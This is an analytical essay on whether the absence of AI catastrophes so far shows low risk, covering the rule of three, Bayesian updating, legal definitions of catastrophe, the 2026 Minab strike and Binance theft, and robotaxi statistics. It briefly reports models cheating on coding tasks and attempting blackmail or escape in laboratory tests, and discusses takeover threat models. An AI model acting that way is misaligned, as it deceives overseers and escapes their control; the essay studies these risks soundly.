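# Inferring catastrophic AI risk from an absence of observed catastrophes

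## The argument that no catastrophe so far means low risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers warn of catastrophes as severe as human extinction. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, which builds AI systems. In a post on 9 September 2026, he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Marcus (2026) reproduced the post in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* and disagreed with it, because he thinks nobody has shown how a hostile machine would get from wanting everyone dead to killing everyone. Many others disagree because people have used AI heavily for years and no such catastrophe has happened.

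Statisticians and engineers were inferring risk from an absence of disasters long before AI. When a drug trial ends without a single bad reaction, or a type of reactor runs for decades without a meltdown, someone has to decide how reassuring that is. AI makes this harder because the systems change every few months and the worst outcome would leave nobody to record it. A *clean record* is a period of real-world use in which nobody has observed the catastrophe of interest. People disagree about what we can conclude from one.

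### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

David Shapiro, a YouTuber who once worked on AI safety, gave perhaps the bluntest version of this argument around April 2025. An open letter of March 2023 had called for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems. Writing as daveshap in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, he pointed out that the pause never came and that "nothing bad happened either". Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) had already asked how many years the world must go on not ending before forecasters admit that their reason for predicting its end was wrong, a question borrowed from the writer Stewart Brand, who asked it about failed forecasts of mass famine.

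In 1965 I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design a better one, which would design a better one still, in a runaway loop. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) counted "exactly zero instances" of that loop in the sixty years to November 2025, and held that the absence demands "a Bayesian update toward skepticism of near-term existential catastrophe". David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued similarly that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" in an August 2025 post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). The pessimists had expected a precursor to catastrophe, in which one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind, but Sacks saw several companies leapfrogging each other. He added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", as quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks"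 scenario* (2025).

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) gives the strongest statement of the argument. Barnett and colleagues published it through Mechanize, a company that aims eventually to automate all valuable work, so they have a stake in the answer. It criticizes the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present training methods give AI systems goals alien to ours, and that such systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues reply that millions of people use AI every day, in situations that training never covered, and often give the systems new tools. If the systems had alien motives, some sign of them should have appeared, yet "we rarely, if ever, catch such AIs plotting to kill everyone". They add that nobody can test a theory that makes predictions about superintelligence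 (AI far more capable than people) but none about earlier systems. Their argument is better than Shapiro's because they identify a rival theory and ask what someone who believed it should have expected to see by now.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they should have expected a different record so far. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on their book's website, they write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as a primate a tenth of the way to being a hominid does not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. They argue that AI systems may show no unambiguously alarming behaviour while they are too weak to be dangerous. They also argue that there has been more worrying behaviour than the argument assumes, citing models that cheated on coding problems and, in laboratory settings, tried blackmail or escape. Barnett and colleagues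 reply that such behaviour is rare, and more human than alien.

The blogger Scott Alexander criticized the form of this argument in an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). In his example, a doctor warns a patient against taking 100 mg of an experimental drug, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient decides the doctor is a fraud. He then takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" does not become a failed prediction each time the thing doesn't happen.

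Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, rejects all numerical estimates of extinction risk from AI. She calls an expert's probability "a hunch with a percent sign", because we have a century of data on plane crashes and none on extinction by AI. She has a point about how people arrive at these figures. But if the lack of data rules out an estimate of 10%, it also rules out one in a million, and the absence of catastrophes so far does provide a little data.

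### Three conclusions and 300 parachutes

People who argue from a clean record tend to switch between three conclusions: that the risk is low, that it is below some number, and that it is lower than we thought. El Louadi asks for an "update" in one place and elsewhere writes of "fundamentally refuting the core mechanism", which is a much stronger claim. An example from outside AI makes the three conclusions easier to distinguish. Suppose a factory tests 300 parachutes picked at random from a new production line, and all 300 open.

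A run of successes can put an upper bound on the failure rate. If one parachute in 100 were faulty, 300 tests in a row would succeed only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), and higher failure rates would make such a run rarer still. Statisticians conventionally reject a failure rate if it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Here they would reject every rate above about 1%, so 1% is the 95% *upper bound*, the highest failure rate that the data do not reject at that confidence level. Dividing three by the number of tests without a failure gives approximately the same bound. The tests do not rule out any rate below 1%. If one parachute in 200 were faulty, the factory would still see 300 successes in a row about 22% of the time.

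Nobody would jump knowing only that the failure rate is below 1%. To call the risk low, the factory needs a best estimate of the actual rate, and 300 successes alone are not enough to produce one. Inferring zero risk from zero failures in 300 is plainly wrong. A sensible estimate has to draw on other knowledge, such as how the production line works and how similar lines have turned out.

**Lower than before.** Suppose an inspector's *prior*, her estimate before the tests, is a 20% chance that the line is bad, meaning that 1 parachute in 100 fails, and an 80% chance that it is good, meaning that 1 in 10,000 fails. A bad line has a 4.9% chance of producing 300 successes, and a good line has a 97.0% chance. The ratio of these chances, about 1 to 20, is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying her prior odds of 1 to 4 by that ratio gives odds of about 1 to 79, so her *posterior*, the probability after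 the tests that the line is bad, is about 1.2%. Her estimate of the chance that the next parachute fails drops from about 1 in 480 to about 1 in 4,500.

The same 300 tests therefore support a bound of 1 in 100 and, for this inspector, an estimate of 1 in 4,500. Someone with a more pessimistic prior would get a higher estimate but the same bound.

*Exposure* is the amount of opportunity an event has had to occur. The factory's exposure is 300 openings. The *hazard rate* is the expected number of events per unit of exposure at a given time. Losing track of exposure can easily distort a forecast. For example, Hubinger spoke of the next decade, but Shendruk restated his figure as a chance of destruction "by 2030". If the danger is spread evenly, 10% over ten years is a hazard rate of about 1% a year, while 10% by the end of 2030 is about 2.5% a year.

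The bound also depends on the unit being counted. In *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, the mathematician John D. Cook uses the example of proofreading a book. After 200 pages without a typo, the bound on the chance of a typo is 1.5% per page. A reader objected that 200 clean sentences would also give 1.5%, which seems absurd. Cook replied that the second figure is the chance of a typo per sentence, not per page. Similarly, millions of daily conversations with AI without a disaster can give a tiny bound on the chance of disaster per conversation, but they give a much weaker bound on the chance per new model, because so many of those conversations are with the same few models.

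Cook also explains that the 95% describes how surprising the data would be if the failure rate were above the bound, not the probability that the rate is below it. Saying "the rate is probably below 1%" requires a prior. An inspector who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would end up 95% sure of almost exactly the same 1% bound.

### A bound of 120 deaths on a risk that may be zero

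A dispute among physicists clearly shows how far an upper bound on a risk can be above the true risk. Around 2000, some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would fuse with ordinary atomic nuclei and grow in a runaway reaction until they consumed the Earth. Cosmic rays have been causing comparable collisions in space for billions of years. If such collisions readily made killer strangelets, the Moon should not have lasted 4.5 billion years, and astronomers should see stars turning into strange matter. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's planned ten-year run was below 2 in 100 million.

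Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to how people interpreted the figure of 2 in 100 million. It is an upper bound, the largest risk compatible with astronomical observations, and everything in the calculation is equally compatible with a risk of zero. Kent adds that the risk is exactly zero if current physical theory is right. Yet a risk of 2 in 100 million, multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive, comes to 120 expected deaths.

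Kent advises judging such a bound by asking whether we would go ahead if we knew that the risk equalled it. He thinks it clear that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone was not enough reassurance, though the bound together with the theoretical arguments might have been. Dar and colleagues went wrong on this point when they wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. That period would contain 50 million ten-year runs. If the risk of each run equalled the bound, the expected number of Earth-destroying accidents would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

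Alarmed readers can misuse an upper bound as easily as complacent readers can, by quoting it as though it were the risk. If the factory had tested only ten parachutes and none had failed, its upper bound would be about 26%, and it would be that high only because the factory had tested so few. A short AI record gives a high upper bound for the same reason.

Kent overstates one point when he writes that a negative result "tells us nothing about the actual value of the risk". A negative result cannot single out a value, but it can make high values less credible, as the inspector's 300 successes did for a high failure rate. The survival of the Moon can do the same for strangelets, provided that, as Kent himself requires, we have failed to see something that we would expect to see if the risk were high.

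### When absence is evidence

If the fault instead appeared only under loads above 100 kilograms, and the factory had tested every parachute with a 70-kilogram dummy, a bad line and a good line would be equally likely to produce those 300 successes. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the tests should not change the inspector's belief, however many she adds. The same is true if the parachutes came down behind a hill and nobody went to look. The absence of an event is evidence of low risk exactly when people would probably have seen the event had the risk been high, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is.

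Much of the disagreement between Barnett and colleagues and Yudkowsky and Soares is about how probable the record up to now would be if the theory of alien motives were true. A reader might start out 50% confident in that theory and think that a record without catastrophe would be nearly certain if the theory were false. If such a record had only a 10% chance under the theory, her confidence should fall to 9%. If it had a 95% chance, her confidence should fall only to 49%. Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory compatible with every possible record gains no support from the record, but the rival theory also gains none where both predict the same thing.

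Low-probability forecasts of catastrophe are hard to test by whether one has happened, even when they specify a date. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, jokes that if humanity is still around in ten years, those who gave a 10% chance of extinction can boast that they were "90 percent right". Survival would be only weak evidence against their forecast. Someone who began evenly split between a 10% risk and no risk would still give the 10% view a probability of 47% after ten years of survival.

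Alexander's drug story is partly right when given the same treatment. A reader commenting on his essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, imagined being 99% sure that something will happen within the next 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. After 500 quiet days, that confidence is still 98%, but after 990 it is about 50%. Silence therefore lowers the forecaster's confidence very little at first and a great deal near the deadline, which is as good an answer as Brand's question is likely to get. This reasoning works only if the forecaster has said when the event should have happened by. Other readers objected that every quiet step should still count a little, and they were right. Surviving 500 mg does tell the patient something, though not much about 1,000 mg.

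### The order of the steps

A sound inference takes its questions in a fixed order, because each answer feeds the next.

1. Define the event, and check both that it has not happened and that people would have noticed it. A parachute that opens late has to count as a failure or a success before anyone starts counting.
2. Count the exposure, in a unit that fits the event.
3. Calculate the upper bound.
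4. Add prior knowledge, which turns a bound into an estimate.
5. Check that past systems resemble future ones. Tests with 70-kilogram dummies are poor evidence about heavier jumpers. This is also the place to weigh the claim that society will adapt to AI gradually.
6. Ask whether survival itself biases the record. Skydivers whose parachutes failed do not come back to complain, and forecasters of doom can only ever be alive to hear that they were wrong.

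For some events the record is so short that the bound at step 3 is nearly useless. Nuclear engineers had this problem with reactor accidents, so they modelled the chains of failures that could cause one and used structured methods to ask experts for probabilities.

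## Deciding what counts as a catastrophe and checking that none has happened

Whether an AI catastrophe has already happened depends on how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe and how much AI must have contributed to it. Legislators and AI companies have written several definitions since 2023. The number of deaths required ranges from one to thousands, depending on the purpose of the definition.

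### From one death to eight billion

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known by its bill number SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers "frontier models", general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A catastrophic risk, in the text copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that destroys or loses more than $1 billion of property. In that incident the model must also do at least one of these things:

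- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Summaries of the law tend to omit that the weapons, the crimes and the evasion of control count only if they also lead to large-scale harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the deaths, the weapons, the crimes and the evasion of control as alternatives. On that reading, a model that evaded its user's control and hurt nobody would qualify, but under the statute it would not. The statute also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which matters for one of the cases below.

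The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the governor signed in December 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed an amended version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that its definition of catastrophic risk is now the same as California's. California also changed its threshold during drafting. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that required more than 100 dead or injured. An accident that killed 80 people would meet the threshold in both final laws but not in either earlier version.

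The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It sets no minimum death toll for the "systemic risks" it covers, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But companies that follow it must report "serious incidents", which include even a single death that a model led to directly or indirectly, as well as serious harm to property.

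AI companies set much higher thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) used similar figures and counted only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

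Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole set even higher thresholds. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), counted 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses as a global catastrophe, but not 10,000 deaths or $10 billion. Karger and colleagues (2023), who ran a forecasting tournament on such risks, defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for extinction, so the most directly relevant record is the one that uses extinction, the highest of these thresholds.

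### Severity, contribution and detection

An event counts against a record of no AI catastrophes only if it was severe enough, AI contributed enough to it, and someone noticed both the harm and AI's role in it.

Whether harm is severe enough to count as a catastrophe depends on how the definition is worded. SB 53, for example, requires the harm to come from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in 200 households over two years, the death toll would be four times the law's threshold but would not count as a catastrophe.

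Contribution is harder to judge, because most disasters have many causes and the definitions differ on how large AI's share must be. "Materially contribute" is a much looser standard than "would not have happened without it". Suppose a team checking a list of military targets overlooks 50% of the mislabelled sites when it works by hand, and 80% when it relies on an AI tool. Out of ten mislabelled sites, it attacks eight with the tool and would have attacked five without it. The tool is responsible for three of the eight mistakes, but nobody can tell which three. Under the looser standard, all eight might count as AI incidents.

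Detection fails in two ways. The harm may not have shown itself yet, as with asbestos, which usually takes decades to cause cancer. An AI-designed weapon that a group has built but not used would also go unnoticed. The other way is that everyone may see the harm without knowing its cause. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory.

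The lack of reported catastrophes is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has already set some serious harm in motion and, if it has, a 60% chance that people would have noticed by now. Having heard of no such harm, she should lower her estimate only to about 4%.

The public may also learn of an incident later than officials do. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but SB 53 exempts those reports from the state's public records law. The office must publish anonymized totals each year, starting in 2027.

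None of this applies to extinction, because we know it hasn't happened, but all of it applies if the threshold is 50 deaths. Two cases from 2026 are hard to classify at that threshold.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, and a separate UN communication in July cited reports of at least 168. All three death tolls are far above 50 but far below the thousands.

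AI's role is disputed. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November, so the fullest account comes from officials who talked to Bloomberg, as summarized in Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls had apparently separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. Maven took in that record and recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated records, but the officials could not explain why staff expected this. Work on target lists had also gone from taking hours to taking minutes.

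There were also many human failures. One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", the military ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Central Command, which ran the operation, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site before the launch. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision.

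The UN mission concluded that the strike was an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have argued that conclusion more convincingly. The finding concerns the people who should have checked the target, and it leaves open whether they would have done so without Maven.

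The strike would probably not meet California's definition. A person chose the target, however hastily, which makes it hard to claim that a model acted with no meaningful human oversight. The point is arguable, because Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, warns that the time for reviewing targets has become so short that meaningful control is difficult. But Maven recommended a target and did not attack one. It is also unclear whether a frontier model had any part in the mistake. Anthropic's Claude works with Maven but does not create targets directly, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, and Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The exclusion for lawful federal activity might not apply, since the UN mission considers the strike a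 war crime.

The harm from the missile strike was detected immediately, but establishing the cause has taken more than nine months so far. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated within a week that the United States was responsible, but leaders then held off for months on ordering the third, a standard intelligence review. An AI contribution would be much easier to miss in a bank failure or an epidemic than in a missile strike on a building that appeared on Google Maps.

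### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record: *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to Futurism's report on Binance's own investigation, the hackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

The loss is six times California's billion-dollar threshold, and SB 53 explicitly counts intangible property. The case for AI's causal role is weaker. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacked tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. An earlier theft partly supports him. The FBI also blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February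 2025, when the hackers got in through a software developer's computer. Such groups can steal more than a billion dollars without an AI tool to hijack, though that doesn't prove they could have robbed Binance without one.

The theft also doesn't fit California's list of conduct well. People planned and directed it, so it was not a theft without human oversight. The owner did lose control of the tool, but only because the thieves had taken it over, which is different from a model evading control.

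| Definition | Minab strike | Binance theft |
|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | Severe enough, but the AI Act does not cover purely military systems | Severe enough; counts if a model covered by the Act led to the loss |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Severe enough; probably fails on the model's conduct | Severe enough; probably fails on the model's conduct |
| OpenAI's severe harm (2025) | No | No |
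| Global catastrophe or extinction | No | No |
| Still to be established | Whether staff would have caught the error without Maven, and what Claude did | How much the hijacked tool added, and whether it ran on a frontier model |

So no AI catastrophe has killed thousands of people or more. Probably none has met California's threshold either, but only because that threshold includes conditions on what the model did. If we drop those conditions and count every severe event to which AI contributed, there is one very plausible case and one possible case from 2026 alone, which makes Shapiro's "nothing bad happened" hard to defend. Barnett and colleagues' argument holds up better, because they were looking for AI systems that act on alien motives, and neither Maven nor Binance's tool appears to have done that.

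### Why a lower bar does not solve the problem

A low threshold gives statisticians the few events they need to estimate a rate and see whether it is rising. Setting it at one death would add cases, and removing it altogether could add the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests. But the lower the threshold, the less the added events resemble the catastrophe that people are arguing about. Someone deciding how to use AI in targeting should study Minab closely, but it provides little evidence about whether AI will kill everyone.

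People can also adjust the definition to suit their conclusion, often unintentionally. A sceptic can say of every incident that it was not the kind of catastrophe he meant, and a pessimist can loosen the definition until some incident meets it. The remedy is to settle the definition, including how much AI must have contributed, before looking at the events.

One proposal is to collect data on small harms, fit a curve to their sizes, and use it to estimate how often enormous harms should occur. The usual curve is a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which huge events are rare but not nearly as rare as under a bell curve. The simplest is a power law, where the share of events at least as large as *x* is (*x*/*m*)^−α. Here *m* is the smallest size in the data, and α determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases.

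This can work well. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2013), Clauset and Woodard fitted several such curves to 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 during that period, so the attack was not as unlikely as it seemed.

AI has far fewer than 13,000 incidents. Suppose that in one year there were ten, each killing at least ten people, and that the best estimate of α was 1. The curve would then give one incident with at least 1,000 deaths every ten years, and one with at least 10 million deaths every 100,000 years. But ten incidents only narrow α to between about 0.5 and 1.7. An incident with at least 10 million deaths would happen once a century if α were 0.5, and once in 100 million years if it were 1.5.

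More incidents would narrow that range, but they would not fix a more basic problem, which is that a curve fitted to small harms describes only whatever caused them. In 1944 an actuary with a perfect record of every explosion in history could have fitted a curve to it, and the curve would have contained no information about nuclear fission. Likewise, incidents involving stale databases and hijacked tools are poor guides to the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. It would need abilities that present systems may not have, and the frequency of targeting errors does not depend on when those abilities arrive.

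Suppose the curve with α equal to 1 is exactly right for ordinary accidents, but there is also a separate 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The true yearly risk of 10 million deaths would then be about 100 times what the curve implies, and the record of small incidents would look the same. The curve can also overstate the risk, because some kinds of accident can kill only a limited number of people. A plane crash, for example, can kill only the people on board and those it hits on the ground.

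Extrapolating from smaller accidents is more reasonable when a larger disaster would be the same accident repeated. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and if one hurried check misses a bad record, the next can miss it too. Data on mistaken strikes could support an estimate of how often AI-assisted targeting will kill 1,000 civilians, but not an estimate for extinction, because no extinctions have been observed.

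## Calculating how high the risk could be after zero events

AI has never caused a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, and we can calculate how high the risk could be before that record would be surprising.

### The rule of three

Call the chance of the event in one trial *p*. The chance of getting through one trial without it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

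(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

That formula is exact. Taking natural logarithms turns the equation into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. This approximation is the shortcut from the parachute example, called the *rule of three*.

Doctors know the rule from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when keyhole surgery was spreading quickly and surgeons were reporting long series of operations without a death or complication. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without cutting a bile duct has ruled out only rates above about 6%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 trials.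 At 30 trials it gives an upper limit of 10%, close to the exact figure of 9.5%, but at ten it gives 30%, compared with an exact figure of 26%.

Statisticians use the Poisson form when exposure is continuous, such as time or distance, instead of a count of separate trials. If the hazard rate is λ and the exposure is *T*, the chance of no events is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/*T*. Unlike a probability, λ can be greater than 1, because it is the expected number of events per unit of exposure. The chance of at least one event in one unit is 1 − e^(−λ).

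The 3 comes from the 95% confidence level. Other levels have different constants, each equal to −ln(1 − confidence). The last column applies the exact formula to a four-year record.

| Confidence | Constant | Bound on the yearly chance after four clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 16% |
| 90% | 2.30 | 44% |
| 95% | 3.00 | 53% |
| 97.5% | 3.69 | 60% |
| 99% | 4.61 | 68% |

The 97.5% row matters because statistical software can label a 97.5% interval as 95% when there are zero events. A 95% interval usually leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that an interval starting at zero can only be wrong at the top, so its confidence level is really 97.5%. Two people can therefore analyse the same clean record, both report "95%", and get upper bounds that differ by almost a quarter.

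### Four years of chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so chatbots have been a mass-market product for four years. If each year is one trial and extinction is the event, the exact 95% upper bound on the risk is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53% a year.

The shortcut gives 3/4, or 75%, which is wrong because ln(1 − *p*) is nowhere near −*p* when *p* is that large. After two years it would have given a probability of 150%. The Poisson form shows what the 75% really is. It is a bound of 0.75 expected events per year, and 1 − e^(−0.75) is again 53%. (One cannot go extinct 0.75 times a year, of course, but the same arithmetic applies to catastrophes that can recur.)

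Like the collider figure, 53% a year is an upper bound and not an estimate, and it offers almost no reassurance. If AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone each year, four years would still pass without that happening about 6% of the time, so four such years are not quite enough to reject even that risk at 95% confidence. At 1% a year, roughly equivalent to Hubinger's figure of 10% in a decade, four years without a catastrophe would be 96% likely. Rejecting a risk of 1% a year at 95% confidence would take about 300 years without one.

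### Counting user-days instead of years

Four years is a very small number of trials, and counting user-days instead gives many more. If an average of 500 million people used a chatbot each day over those four years, there were about 730 billion user-days without an extinction. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 4 in a trillion per user-day, which sounds far more comforting than 53% per year.

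It is the same bound. At the same scale of use, next year will contain about 183 billion user-days, and 183 billion times 4 in a trillion is about 0.75 expected events, or a 53% chance of at least one. Counting people multiplies the past exposure by 500 million, but it multiplies next year's exposure by 500 million too. In general:

bound on expected events in a future period = 3 × (future exposure ÷ past exposure)

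The units cancel, so measuring exposure in minutes, conversations or words would give the same answer. The bound for next year improves only if past exposure grows relative to next year's, which takes more years if use stays steady.

If use is growing, counting in user-days instead of a coarser unit gives a higher forecast of risk. If a billion people a day use chatbots next year, the bound doubles to 1.5 expected events, or a 78% chance of at least one. Anyone who counts user-days because the risk per user-day looks so small should also accept this higher forecast.

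The choice of unit matters when different kinds of exposure grow at different speeds. If the danger comes from people using AI, user-days are a sensible unit. If it comes from each new model having some chance of being the dangerous one, the unit should be releases. With 40 major releases in four years and ten more next year, the bound for next year is again 53%, however many people use them. If the danger is instead proportional to the computing power used in training, and that quadruples every year, the four past years would contribute 1, 4, 16 and 64 units, a total of 85, and next year alone would contribute 256. The bound would then be nine expected events, which puts almost no limit on the probability of a catastrophe. The right unit depends on how one thinks a catastrophe would come about, and it can't be worked out from the clean record.

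### When a thousand cars are one trial

The step from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)^*n* assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for another. Copies of the same software often break this assumption, as self-driving cars have shown. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco and many of Waymo's driverless taxis froze at once, jamming major intersections (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Several crashes seem to have resulted (Understanding AI, 2026, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*). On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into the same construction closure near Burlingame, California (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less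 than humans*). Six days later, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways.

Suppose 1,000 robotaxis run for three days without a failure, for a total of 3,000 clean car-days. If the true average is one failure per 1,000 car-days and the cars fail independently, a clean run like this has only a 5% chance, so the rule of three just rules out that failure rate. But if all 1,000 cars share one fault that stops the whole fleet on one day in 1,000, the average is the same and three clean days have a 99.7% chance. The record then contains only three independent trials instead of 3,000, and the exact 95% upper bound from three trials is a 63% chance of failure per day.

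Whether the cars count as separate trials depends on what makes them fail. 1,000 cars are close to 1,000 trials if the failure is a burst tyre, but more like one trial if it is a mistake in how the software reads a dark traffic light. Similarly, if one chatbot user in ten million gets a harmful answer because of his exact wording, millions of conversations are a good way to find out how often that happens. But if a model would act against its users only after some change in the outside world, every copy would encounter that change at about the same time, and the conversations beforehand would provide very little evidence about that risk.

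Shared weaknesses can be hard to find even when engineers look for them. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on satellite navigation and assured safety assessors that his program had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Thousands of copies could have run for years without revealing this dependence, and then a single jammer could have disabled every copy within its range.

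Ladkin sets out other conditions for using the rule on software. The operators must have detected every failure, the chance of failure must stay constant, and future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. He thinks showing this is close to infeasible for something as complicated as an operating system, and it seems no easier for a chatbot. Whether future AI will resemble past AI is a separate and large question. Where the conditions hold, showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes 30,000 uses without a failure at 95% confidence, or 46,000 at 99%. Ladkin also describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the requirement holds, which is the misreading Cook warned against.

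### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

Robotaxis probably have the best-measured exposure of any AI system, because Waymo publishes its mileage and US law requires it to report crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

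This answer depends heavily on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would cut the required distance from 275 million miles to about 64 million. The answer also assumes that nobody dies, so Kalra and Paddock call 275 million a lower bound. Their figures for cars that do have fatal crashes are far larger. Estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 people would die. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant difference, and more than 11 billion for an 80% chance.

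Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At about 17 million miles a month, they must have passed 275 million in July. That distance alone does not meet Kalra and Paddock's test, because people have died in crashes involving the cars. Zipper counted two fatal crashes in the first 127 million miles. In one, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and the collision threw him in front of another car.

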